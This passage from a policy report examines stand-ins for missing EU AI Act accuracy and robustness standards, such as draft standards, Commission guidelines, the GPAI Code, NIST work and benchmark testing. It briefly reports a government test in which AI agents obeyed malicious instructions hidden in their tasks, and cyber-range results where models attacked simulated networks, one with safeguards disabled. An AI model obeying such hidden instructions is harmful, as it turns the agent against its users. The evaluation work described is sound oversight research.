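The rise in average confidence from 27% to 79% is also not clearly an improvement. If the 79% covers all answers, the software is now overconfident, because only 68% of its answers are correct. A standard could require providers to compare average confidence with accuracy.

Autischer and colleagues acknowledge that passing the catalogue had no legal effect, because it is not a harmonised standard and does not replace the Act's conformity assessment. The software also could not go on the market through self-assessment, because a notified body must assess biometric systems until harmonised standards exist.

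### Draft standards

BSI's *BS EN 18286 Artificial intelligence* (2025) gave companies the draft of the quality-management standard almost a year before the final text had legal effect. Annex IV calls for a list of other relevant standards and specifications the provider has applied, so a company that followed the draft could at least record this in its file.

Adam Leon Smith wrote at the time that following the draft would "hopefully" give a presumption of conformity once it was adopted and cited. Early users risked the text changing, and it did change after the enquiry.

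Neither the accuracy nor the robustness part of JTC 21's framework has a draft edition on sale, so the X-ray company has to use related documents. It could take its metrics from the European draft on computer vision and its test for a new scanner from the international draft on statistical robustness. Its notified body may know both documents, which would make the evidence easier to discuss. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would not show how many cancers the software finds.

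Draft standards help the hiring tool's provider less, because an authority may not inspect the provider's file until years later, when the finished standard may contradict the draft.

### Commission guidelines

The Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for publishing guidelines on which systems are high-risk. CADE's *EU Commission to delay high risk AI guidance* counts the postponement that followed as a second missed deadline. The Commission published a draft on 19 May, with comments open until 23 June, as Duball reported in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. As of early December, there is no public sign of a final version.

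The draft helps a provider work out whether Article 15 applies to its system, but not how to comply. That is useful because legislators narrowed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. According to the preamble by the European Parliament and Council, the term no longer covers AI used only for convenience, efficiency or quality control unrelated to safety. In 2025, Zanon Diaz and colleagues had assumed that software inspecting heart valves in a factory was high-risk, but noted that no law or standard explicitly classified it that way. The new definition probably still covers software that checks the valves for cracks, but not software that checks for crooked labels.

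The Commission's guidelines are not binding, so a hiring company that relied on them could still lose in court. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the firm regards the draft as a strong indication of the Commission's approach and expects national authorities to follow it.

Article 96 of the Act also requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15. These would be a better substitute for an accuracy standard. They could explain, for example, whether a provider may weigh resilience against accuracy.

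The Commission has sometimes treated the different kinds of support as interchangeable. Duball quotes Renate Nikolay, a senior Commission official, telling a parliamentary committee in January that postponement would allow more time for "either guidelines or specification or standards". The proposal to postpone the duties also treated them as interchangeable, as Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. Guidelines are much less useful than a standard to a company facing an inspection, because they leave the burden of proof with the company.

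### Common specifications

Common specifications are the only substitute that would give a provider the same legal protection as a harmonised standard, which is a presumption of conformity. The text on the European Commission's *Article 41* page grants this presumption for whatever requirements the specifications cover, although a Commission FAQ describes it as "unique to harmonised standards".

The Commission may adopt them only under these conditions:

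- It has asked the European standards bodies for a standard on the requirement.
- The bodies refused, missed the deadline, paid too little attention to fundamental rights, or delivered something that does not match the request.
- No cited standard covers the requirement, and the Commission does not expect to cite one "within a reasonable period".

Accuracy and robustness clearly meet the first two conditions. The citation of EN 18286 doesn't prevent common specifications on them either, because that standard supports Article 17, which is in a different section of the Act. The remaining question is what counts as a "reasonable period", which Article 41 doesn't define. If the Commission expects to cite an accuracy standard in early 2028, it could call the wait reasonable because the work is difficult, or unreasonable because the duties for hiring tools will already have begun.

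According to the Act's preamble, in the text on SpringLex, the Commission should take into account whether technical complexity has caused the delay before it considers common specifications. This makes it harder for the Commission to step in on the subjects where companies most need help. But if hundreds of specialists have struggled to write a robustness test, Commission officials are unlikely to produce a good one in a few months.

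The procedure also takes time, because the Commission has to inform its committee on standards, consult the AI Act's advisory forum and put the text to a committee of member states. The forum adopted its rules of procedure only on 16 November 2026, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

No common specifications exist under the AI Act. MLex's *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays* reported that the Commission was not considering any, which matches what the Commission told the Ombudsman in February.

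Common specifications would leave providers less freedom than a standard, though MLex's word "mandatory" is slightly too strong. A provider that departs from a common specification must show that its own solution is at least equivalent. If a Commission specification required cancer-detection software to find at least 90% of cancers, a company whose software found 88% would have to show that it met the law equally well in some other way, perhaps by raising far fewer false alarms.

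Such a minimum might not last, because once the Commission cites a harmonised standard on the same requirement, it must repeal the matching parts of the common specification. If JTC 21's accuracy standard explains how to measure and justify a score but sets no minimum, the 90% minimum could disappear when the standard is cited. The Commission could avoid this by excluding minimum scores from the citation, if the standard's clauses can be separated that way.

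### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

A hiring tool built on a language model depends partly on a model that another company made. The Act sets separate duties for makers of such models. Since 2025 they have been able to sign a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission endorsed.

The Code's chapter on safety and security is for makers of the most capable models, which the Act classifies as posing "systemic risk". Signatories promise to evaluate their models with up-to-date methods, decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and in most cases bring in independent evaluators. The evaluations concern dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, not whether a model scores CVs correctly. The Code comes closer to addressing robustness when it asks for safeguards that withstand deliberate attempts to get around them. But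 these need only be "sufficiently" robust, which leaves the required level unspecified, as "appropriate" does in Article 15.

So the hiring tool's provider still has to test accuracy itself. The Code requires signatories to give documentation to companies that build on their models, and the provider can use this in its file. But a general description of a language model doesn't show how the finished tool treats an applicant with a career break.

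Model makers may use the Code to demonstrate compliance, but it gives no presumption of conformity. According to the European Parliament's research note, only harmonised standards would give that presumption, and by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. Article 41 makes such a request the first condition for adopting common specifications, so the Commission cannot adopt those for these models either, and the Code has no official alternative for now.

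Even the fairly detailed GPAI Code of Practice needs interpretation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) provides a legal analysis of one commitment, which covers who inside a company is responsible for risk. It concentrates on one measure, which divides this responsibility into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and it ends with a checklist. The analysis appeared on 28 October 2026, more than a year after the Code.

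Verification is a larger weakness. In November 2026, several civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. According to Uuk, they want the EU to be able to check these claims, including how much computing power a company used and what its evaluations found.

### Sector rules

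Medical device law is probably the X-ray company's best substitute, because its notified body is used to judging whether a product's benefits outweigh its errors. But device law sets no general minimum for AI accuracy.

Medical device manufacturers follow more specific procedures. Zanon Diaz and colleagues describe three stages for approving inspection software. The manufacturer confirms that it has installed the cameras, computers and software correctly, then that the system works under the expected conditions, and finally that it gives consistent results in normal production. The test items should include borderline defects as well as obvious ones. The manufacturer must validate the system again if it changes the software or its acceptance limits, or retrains the model.

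The last rule would also work well for other AI systems, because it ties a test result to one version of the software. It would help less with robustness in hospitals, because the factory controls its own cameras and lighting, while the X-ray company may not know that a hospital has bought a new scanner.

Banking rules come closer to a test of accuracy. Under the EU's capital requirements, a bank needs its supervisor's permission before it can use its own credit risk models to calculate how much capital to hold. It must also regularly compare predicted defaults with actual ones. If a model predicts that 200 of 10,000 borrowers will default and 400 do, the bank and its supervisor can see the error.

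These rules leave out the people the AI Act is mainly meant to protect. As with hiring, nobody learns how rejected applicants would have done, so the comparison can't show how many good applicants the model turned away. The capital rules exist to keep banks solvent, and a model that is too strict with one group of applicants poses little danger to a bank. The AI Act lets banks meet most of the quality-management duty by following their existing governance rules, but it has no similar provision for Article 15.

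### NIST's framework and US state laws

The United States has no federal law equivalent to Article 15. American companies commonly use the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. It groups its advice under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage.

NIST's framework sensibly advises an organisation to test its system in conditions similar to those of actual use, show that it is "valid and reliable", and document how far the results apply elsewhere. The X-ray company would test on images from hospitals like its customers' and state which scanners it had left out. NIST deliberately does not prescribe how much risk is tolerable, so a company could follow the framework with a detection rate of 94% or 70%.

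NIST has added more specific documents, including a 2024 profile for generative AI and a January 2026 draft on testing language models with automated benchmarks. The benchmark draft would help the hiring tool's provider plan its tests and report how uncertain the results are, but it is also guidance and sets no pass mark.

Some states have nevertheless given NIST's work legal weight. Texas's AI law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, prohibits a few practices, including developing AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A company has a defence if it discovers a violation through its own review while substantially complying with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. Colorado's 2024 act, as first passed, offered a similar defence to companies that found and corrected a violation and followed NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001. Lawmakers postponed that act before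 it applied to anyone and kept debating a replacement.

A company qualifies for these defences by having a process, whereas the AI Act's presumption is tied to specific requirements. An American court would have to decide what it means to comply "substantially" with a set of recommendations, which may be no easier than deciding what level of accuracy is "appropriate".

### Tests by outsiders

A public body can measure accuracy without waiting for a standard if it has a well-defined task and enough data. NIST has done this with face recognition for more than two decades. Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on photographs the developers have not seen. In 2019 it published results by demographic group for 189 algorithms from 99 developers. Many of the algorithms produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for some groups than for others. Few companies would have volunteered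 that figure, and their self-assessments would not have been comparable.

NIST does not pass or fail the software, so a police force and a phone maker can use the same results and set different limits. Its method depends on a task that is much the same everywhere and on government collections of millions of labelled photographs. These conditions are difficult to reproduce for cancer detection and even harder for hiring.

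Newer government institutes concentrate on general-purpose models. The UK's AI Security Institute mostly tests whether models have dangerous capabilities. Its American counterpart, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has also tested something closer to robustness. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. This comparison is useful for a company choosing a model, but it doesn't show whether the American models were robust enough. The center is also part of a government that wants American models to win customers from Chinese ones, so an independent repeat of the test would be valuable.

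Private evaluators can be more specialised, but they usually depend on the developer for access. A developer that chooses its evaluator, the scope of the test and the publication date has considerable influence over what the public learns.

The EU's AI Office does not have to rely on goodwill in the same way, because since 27 July 2026 it has been able to demand information from makers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and impose fines, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. For a continuing breach, it can add a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover, which is €500,000 for a company that takes in €10 million a day. The Commission has so far asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents, Uuk reports. These powers do not apply to the X-ray software, which remains the responsibility of notified bodies and national authorities.

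### Do substitutes become the standard?

By the time an accuracy standard arrives, the X-ray company will have collected its test images, trained its staff and persuaded a notified body to accept its method. The notified body will probably expect a similar method from its next client. Such companies have a reason to ask JTC 21 for a standard that matches what they already do, and large ones have the staff to attend its meetings.

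This influence seems to have limits. ISO/IEC 42001 was the obvious stand-in for a European quality-management standard, and many companies had an interest in keeping it, but JTC 21 still wrote a different one.

For general-purpose models, the substitute, the Code of Practice, is already much closer to being the standard. According to the European Parliament's note, the Commission presents it as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards. Model makers benefit because they took part in the consultations on the Code and can set their own levels of acceptable risk. The Commission also benefits, because it can endorse and interpret a code without waiting for CEN and CENELEC. Those who would have had a say through a public enquiry and a national vote probably lose the most.

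The lack of standards may save small companies money or cost them more. The Code and NIST's framework are free, while most standards are not. But a small provider that has to invent and defend its own test must pay lawyers and statisticians for work that a shared method would partly replace.

For hiring tools, a common practice may never form, because providers have no reason to show each other their files. One provider could set a minimum of 60% and another 80%. An authority that thought 60% too low would have to explain why without a cited standard or common specification to compare it with. That uncertainty favours the provider with the lower figure, at least until a court or an authority rejects such a figure.

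The table compares the substitutes as of early December 2026.

| Substitute | Who issues it | What it offers on accuracy and robustness | Legal effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | The provider | Own metrics, tests and minimum scores | Required by the AI Act; no presumption of conformity | The provider chooses its own pass mark |
| Draft standards | CEN-CENELEC, ISO and IEC | Metrics and test methods from related drafts | None before citation | The text can change; no draft edition on accuracy or robustness in JTC 21's framework |
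| Guidelines on high-risk systems | European Commission | Help in deciding whether Article 15 applies | Not binding | Only a draft; covers classification, not compliance |
| Common specifications | European Commission | Could set methods and minimum scores | Presumption of conformity | None exist for AI |
| Code of Practice | Independent experts, with the Commission's endorsement | Evaluation of dangerous capabilities and safeguards | Can help show compliance; no presumption | Does not cover accuracy in a particular use; relies on companies' own declarations |
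| Medical device rules | EU legislators and standards bodies | Clinical evidence and validation | Binding, but do not yet replace Article 15 | No general minimum for AI accuracy |
| Bank capital rules | EU legislators and bank supervisors | Comparison of predicted and actual defaults | Binding, but do not replace Article 15 | Do not count good applicants whom the bank rejected |
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST | Advice on testing in realistic conditions | Voluntary; related NIST guidance supports a defence in Texas | No tolerable level of risk |
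| Outside tests | Government institutes and private evaluators | Independent, sometimes comparable results | Evidence only | Few tasks covered; access often depends on the developer |

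## Can standards keep pace with changing AI models?

The Commission first asked for AI standards in May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4. The standards on accuracy and robustness are unlikely to have legal effect before the second half of 2027. A test that looked demanding when JTC 21 began drafting could be trivial by the time companies have to use it.

Tests become outdated faster for some products than for others. Tumours don't change much, so the X-ray company's collection of confirmed cancers should stay useful for years. The hiring tool runs on another company's language model, which may change every few months. Tests of resistance to attack become outdated whenever attackers get better tools.

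### How fast standards and models move

Almost 41 months passed between the Commission's first request and the citation of EN 18286. Revisions are slow too. ISO/IEC published its specification on measuring classifiers in 2022 and registered the draft replacement in May 2026. Standards bodies normally check at least every five years whether a standard needs revising, an interval that suits slow-changing products better than software.

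The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures progress in hacking by the length of the tasks models can complete, based on how long a human expert would take. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Over 41 months, the tasks would become about 420 times as long at the faster rate and about 35 times as long at the slower one. These extrapolations are very rough, but even the lower figure suggests that a hacking test of fixed difficulty would be outdated before a standard could be written.

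### When the answers leak

Language models learn from huge collections of web pages, which can include test questions and their answers. Researchers call this contamination, and it helped end the use of SWE-bench Verified, a programming test that OpenAI released in August 2024. The test consists of 500 real faults from 12 open-source projects. A model reads a description of each fault and changes the code, and hidden checks show whether the fix works.

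Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores. Every leading model it examined could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for at least some tasks.

Some of the hidden checks were also faulty. One required a function name that was not in the description, so a correct fix that used another name failed. OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them (82 problems, or about 16% of the whole test). A model with no inside knowledge could therefore hardly have scored above 84%, and the best score was already 80.9%. The research group Epoch AI also labels the test "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

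ISO/IEC TS 4213 prohibits contamination, meaning test samples that are also in the training data, but this rule is hard to apply to products built on another company's model. The X-ray company can check for overlap by comparing its own files. The hiring tool's provider can't, because it has never seen the data used to train its language model. OpenAI looked for contamination by using one model to prompt another about each task over 15 rounds. This method can prove that a model was trained on the answers, but a negative result doesn't prove that it wasn't.

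Secret test questions would help, but they don't fit easily into a harmonised standard. Harmonised standards are part of EU law, and the Court of Justice has found an overriding public interest in letting people read them. JTC 21 would have to keep the questions out of the standard and let a public body hold them, much as NIST holds the photographs for its face recognition tests.

### When every model passes

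A test is saturated when the best systems all score close to the maximum. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI predicted that tests on networks without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish the best models from each other.

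AISI then built harder ones. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted weakness, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It took five months to design, build and secure. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's model broke in on all 12 runs in November, at a median cost of $168. AISI's chief executive had expected the network to hold "for a lot longer". AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do with it.

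Saturation matters less for a legal standard than for research, because a notified body doesn't have to rank products. A test is still worth running even if every product passes it, as with brake tests for new cars.

Tests of resistance to attack are an exception because attackers improve even if the product stays the same. Suppose a standard required two specialists to spend five days attacking the X-ray software. That might have been a serious test in 2023, but by 2027 an attacker could have a model do more for a few hundred dollars. AISI also found that models got further with more computing, up to the highest amount it tried. A standard would therefore have to specify how much computing the testers use, and somebody would have to keep raising the figure.

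### When the same question gets different answers

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and closely related versions of a question.

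Chance alone could explain much of the drop. If a model has an independent 97% chance of being right on each try, it will be right four times in a row only about 89% of the time. The models are also probably more reliable on ordinary tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in May or June.

Even so, the same models scored about 11 points lower on the same questions when the scoring rule changed. If a standard required only an accuracy figure, a provider could report the higher one. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to "perform consistently", which is a good argument for requiring the lower figure as well.

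Variation also makes it hard for a second laboratory to confirm a result. Bisconti and Galisai propose checking for stable measured properties instead of identical outputs. Under their proposal, the provider first fixes the software version and random settings to get a baseline, then varies the conditions as they would vary in real use and reports how much the results change. The provider also supplies a ready-made test environment so that outsiders can repeat the measurement.

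Suppose the hiring tool sorts 1,000 CVs into suitable and unsuitable. Over 20 runs, it agrees with a panel of recruiters on an average of 82% of the CVs, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. About 95% of further runs should fall between 80.4% and 83.6%. A laboratory that got 81% would have confirmed the result, while one that got 78% would have to look for a difference in the set-up. Twenty runs are quick for CVs but not for software that works alone for long periods, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, whose median run on Zero Energy lasted more than 15 hours.

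A stable average can also hide unstable decisions. Consider two hiring tools that are both right about 90% of applicants on any single run:

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on a single run | 90% | 90% |
| Right on all of four runs | 90% | 66% |
| Who gets the wrong result | The same applicants every time | Different applicants each time |

Both tools would meet a rule based only on averages. Tool A may be rejecting one group of people every time, while an applicant's result from tool B depends partly on luck. A standard should probably require both figures and a breakdown of who gets the wrong result.

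### When the model changes after the test

A company that makes a language model can update it without changing its name. The provider of a hiring tool built on that model may then have a test report for a version that no longer runs. The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, but the provider can't judge whether a change is substantial if it doesn't know about the change. The provider can ask the model maker for a fixed version, but makers eventually retire old versions, and then the provider has to test again.

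Bisconti and Galisai point out that one evaluation at launch is not enough, but repeating the full evaluation after every change could cost too much. They want standards to specify what a provider can monitor continuously, what it should test periodically, and which changes require a formal reassessment.

Continuous monitoring can be quite simple. If a new scanner's darker images caused the X-ray software to flag about 5% of patients instead of about 9%, for example, the company would notice within weeks, without waiting for confirmed diagnoses. But it would still need a proper test to find out whether the software was missing more cancers, raising fewer false alarms, or both.

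The hiring tool's provider could run the same few hundred CVs through it every week and compare the scores. This would catch many unannounced updates at little cost. It would miss changes that affect only applicants unlike those in the sample, so the provider would have to renew the sample from time to time.

A standard that required these checks would also need a limit for each. A limit that is too tight will make the provider waste time on harmless fluctuations, and one that is too loose could let a real decline go unnoticed for months. As with accuracy, a horizontal standard could give the method for calculating the limit but probably not the figure.

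### Lasting procedures and replaceable tests

JTC 21 could limit the standard to the durable parts of testing, such as statistical rules and procedures for choosing, checking and retiring tests, and name the current tests in a separate, replaceable list. Statistical rules last a long time. In 2036, just as today, a company that wants to show a sensitivity of at least 95% with 95% confidence will need to test its system on 59 cancers without a miss.

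OpenAI's experience suggests that good replacement benchmarks are difficult to produce. When it gave up SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The leading models' pass rate on that test rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. A model that solved every sound task and none of the broken ones would have scored about 70%, so at least about 10 points of the best score must have come from broken tasks.

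Checking the test also took a lot of work. Software flagged 286 suspicious tasks, and five engineers reviewed each one. But OpenAI found that AI agents could do much of the checking, and that their judgements largely overlapped with the engineers'. Maintaining tests may therefore take less work as models improve, although somebody independent should review the agents' judgements if a company's product depends on the result.

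Frequent updates also pose a legal difficulty. If the accuracy standard pointed to a list of tests that changed every six months, the Commission would in effect be approving tests it had never seen. It could review each new list, but that would delay the updates.

Sceptics can object that a standard built to last may not require anything measurable. EN 18286 will probably stay usable as models change, because a provider can follow it with any model, but for the same reason it can't show whether a score of 94 in 100 is enough. The same objection applies to a procedure for choosing tests if the company can choose an easy test.

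The opposite risk is a standard that changes so often that companies can't plan. Suppose the minimum sensitivity is 92%, and the X-ray software scores 94% on this year's test images and 91% on next year's. The company would lose its presumption of conformity without having changed its software, perhaps only because the new images were harder. Testers could reduce this problem by testing software on both sets of images for a year and adjusting the minimum for the difference in difficulty. Companies would also need a transition period, which the EU has often allowed when a new edition replaces an old one. A transition of a year or more is harmless when the sensitivity test changes, but it is too long for an update to the list of attacks.

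### A separate layer for each sector

Bisconti and Galisai propose keeping test methods in general standards and thresholds in sector standards, which would also make updates easier. Hospitals and railways could use the same test for unfamiliar inputs with different limits, and laboratories could reuse their tools and skills. If radiologists later decided that software should find 95% of cancers instead of 90%, a committee could revise one short document without reopening the rules for trains.

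Tamponi and colleagues propose a similar structure for robustness. For each sector, they would add a catalogue of the changes a system might face, sorted by use, data and type of model, with likely causes and remedies. For medical scans, the catalogue could include differences in scanner model, patient size and radiation dose.

The layers are partly a response to the Joint Research Centre's wish for general requirements that are also precise. Precise requirements for a hiring tool will often be wrong for a train, and a clause loose enough to cover both gives neither provider much guidance. Moving the precise parts to sector standards is a sensible solution, but it creates more documents, each with its own drafting, enquiry and review. Annex III alone covers eight areas, and JTC 21 has so far produced one cited standard in more than three years.

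Sector standards also need authorities that understand both layers. Bisconti and Galisai warn that the sector authority and the digital technology authority may each assume the other is responsible. For the X-ray software, a single notified body could probably handle both layers. Medicine would be a sensible place to start, because its committees are used to setting minimum scores and doctors can eventually check the answers.

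### A repository of current methods

Tamponi and colleagues suggest that the European standards bodies maintain an online repository to keep robustness methods up to date between editions of a standard. It would link each risk to recommended tests, explain the tests' limitations, and list suitable benchmarks and regulatory sandboxes, which are test environments supervised by national authorities. Providers could propose new methods and describe what had worked for them. The standards bodies would then see which parts of a standard needed revising.

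If a new type of scanner came onto the market, for example, the X-ray company could look up how others had tested for it instead of waiting for the next edition. Providers' contributions to the repository would only be informative, so the burden of proof would not change. A notified body could accept a method from the repository but would not have to.

Tamponi and colleagues mention the OECD's catalogue of tools and metrics for trustworthy AI as a possible model for a repository, but add that it is out of date. A repository needs permanent staff to test submissions and remove bad ones, and it is unclear who would pay for them, since standards bodies earn part of their income by selling documents. Companies also have little reason to report methods that made their products look bad. Public funding and a duty to record failed tests as well as successful ones would address some of these problems.

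### NIST's zero drafts

NIST is trying to speed up the start of the process. In 2025 it began piloting "zero drafts", which are preliminary texts that it writes before a standards committee begins work. NIST collects suggestions from anyone, publishes an outline or draft for comment, and then offers the result to a standards body, which can change it freely. Early topics included documenting datasets and models, and testing and evaluating AI.

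Shortening the drafting stage could save time. EN 18286 spent 29 of its 41 months in drafting, so halving that stage would have saved more than a year. NIST also accepts comments from people who can't attend years of meetings. JTC 21 sought a similar time saving with a small drafting group in October 2025, but that approach involved fewer people.

But a zero draft can't settle the disputes that come later. JTC 21's working group already had a text on accuracy and robustness in January 2026, but neither part has reached public enquiry. A text by an American agency would also lack the AI Act's definition of risk and its links to European law. Such a text would be most useful for test methods, which SC 42 could develop and Europe could then build on.

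### China's state-led standards

China has produced numerical limits for AI much faster. Its rules for generative AI services took effect in August 2023, and by the end of February 2024 its national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, had published a document on how to meet them. Providers following it must keep and update a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, draw at least 1,000 of them for a test, and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of those drawn. A national standard based on the document took effect in November 2025.

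Companies and research institutes help write Chinese standards, but government bodies choose which ones to develop and approve the final versions. In 2021 the government set a target of developing national standards in less than 18 months on average. Companies could also use a technical document issued quickly while the full standard was still being developed.

The Chinese limits are easier to set than a minimum for cancer detection, because they mainly concern content that the state has already decided to restrict, including political content. Providers also write their own question banks, so two companies that score 90% may have passed very different tests. China has therefore moved quickly largely because its government makes the value judgements itself. The EU could make some of these judgements through common specifications without copying the rest of the Chinese system, but patients,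 workers and companies would first need a real chance to object.

### The proposed Standardisation Regulation

On 6 October 2026, the Commission proposed a new Standardisation Regulation to replace the 2012 law under which it requests and cites standards. The proposal aims to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The six years presumably include preparation and citation as well as the committee's work. The table lists the main changes the newspaper reported and what each could mean for accuracy and robustness.

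| Proposed change | Possible effect |
|---|---|
| Clearer deadlines for the standards that the Commission requests | Probably small, since CEN and CENELEC have already missed two deadlines for AI |
| Clearer rules on common specifications | The Commission could step in sooner when a standard is late |
| Wider use of outside technical specifications, under set conditions | The EU could use a test method that another organisation keeps up to date |
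| Use of interim outputs to support conformity | The X-ray company might get some legal benefit from an unfinished standard |
| Contributions from other standards development organisations | Specialists in AI testing could write parts that JTC 21 has no time for |

Using interim outputs could help the most, because a draft currently has no legal effect, however good it is. But companies would need to know what happens if the final text differs. Outside specifications best suit tests that become outdated quickly, provided the conditions prevent a few large companies from writing the tests for their own products.

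Four years is still more than twice as long as SWE-bench Verified lasted, so test questions would need to stay out of standards even if the proposal worked as planned.

Reactions so far have been mostly favourable in principle. OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technology, welcomed the proposal (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*). The Commission expects savings of €300 million a year (Bonini, 2026, *Norme tecniche per le imprese, la proposta di regolamento*). Small businesses are more wary. Their association SMEunited objected that the text could reduce their role to standards that support EU legislation (EUbusiness, 2026, *New Standardisation Regulation*). On 3 December, SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) supported the aims but called for stronger representation of small companies.

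Common specifications may be the hardest part to agree on. Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) warned in *Common Specifications* that adding them to more laws before the reform could cause fragmentation and uncertainty. Legislators also have the Ombudsman's November request for more openness to consider, since the new law would be an obvious place for rules on publishing experts' affiliations or meeting minutes.

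The Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the text. They needed about eight months for the urgent changes to the AI Act. At that pace, the new regulation would appear in June 2027, when the accuracy and robustness drafts should already be in or near their public enquiries. The regulation is more likely to affect the second editions of those standards than the first.
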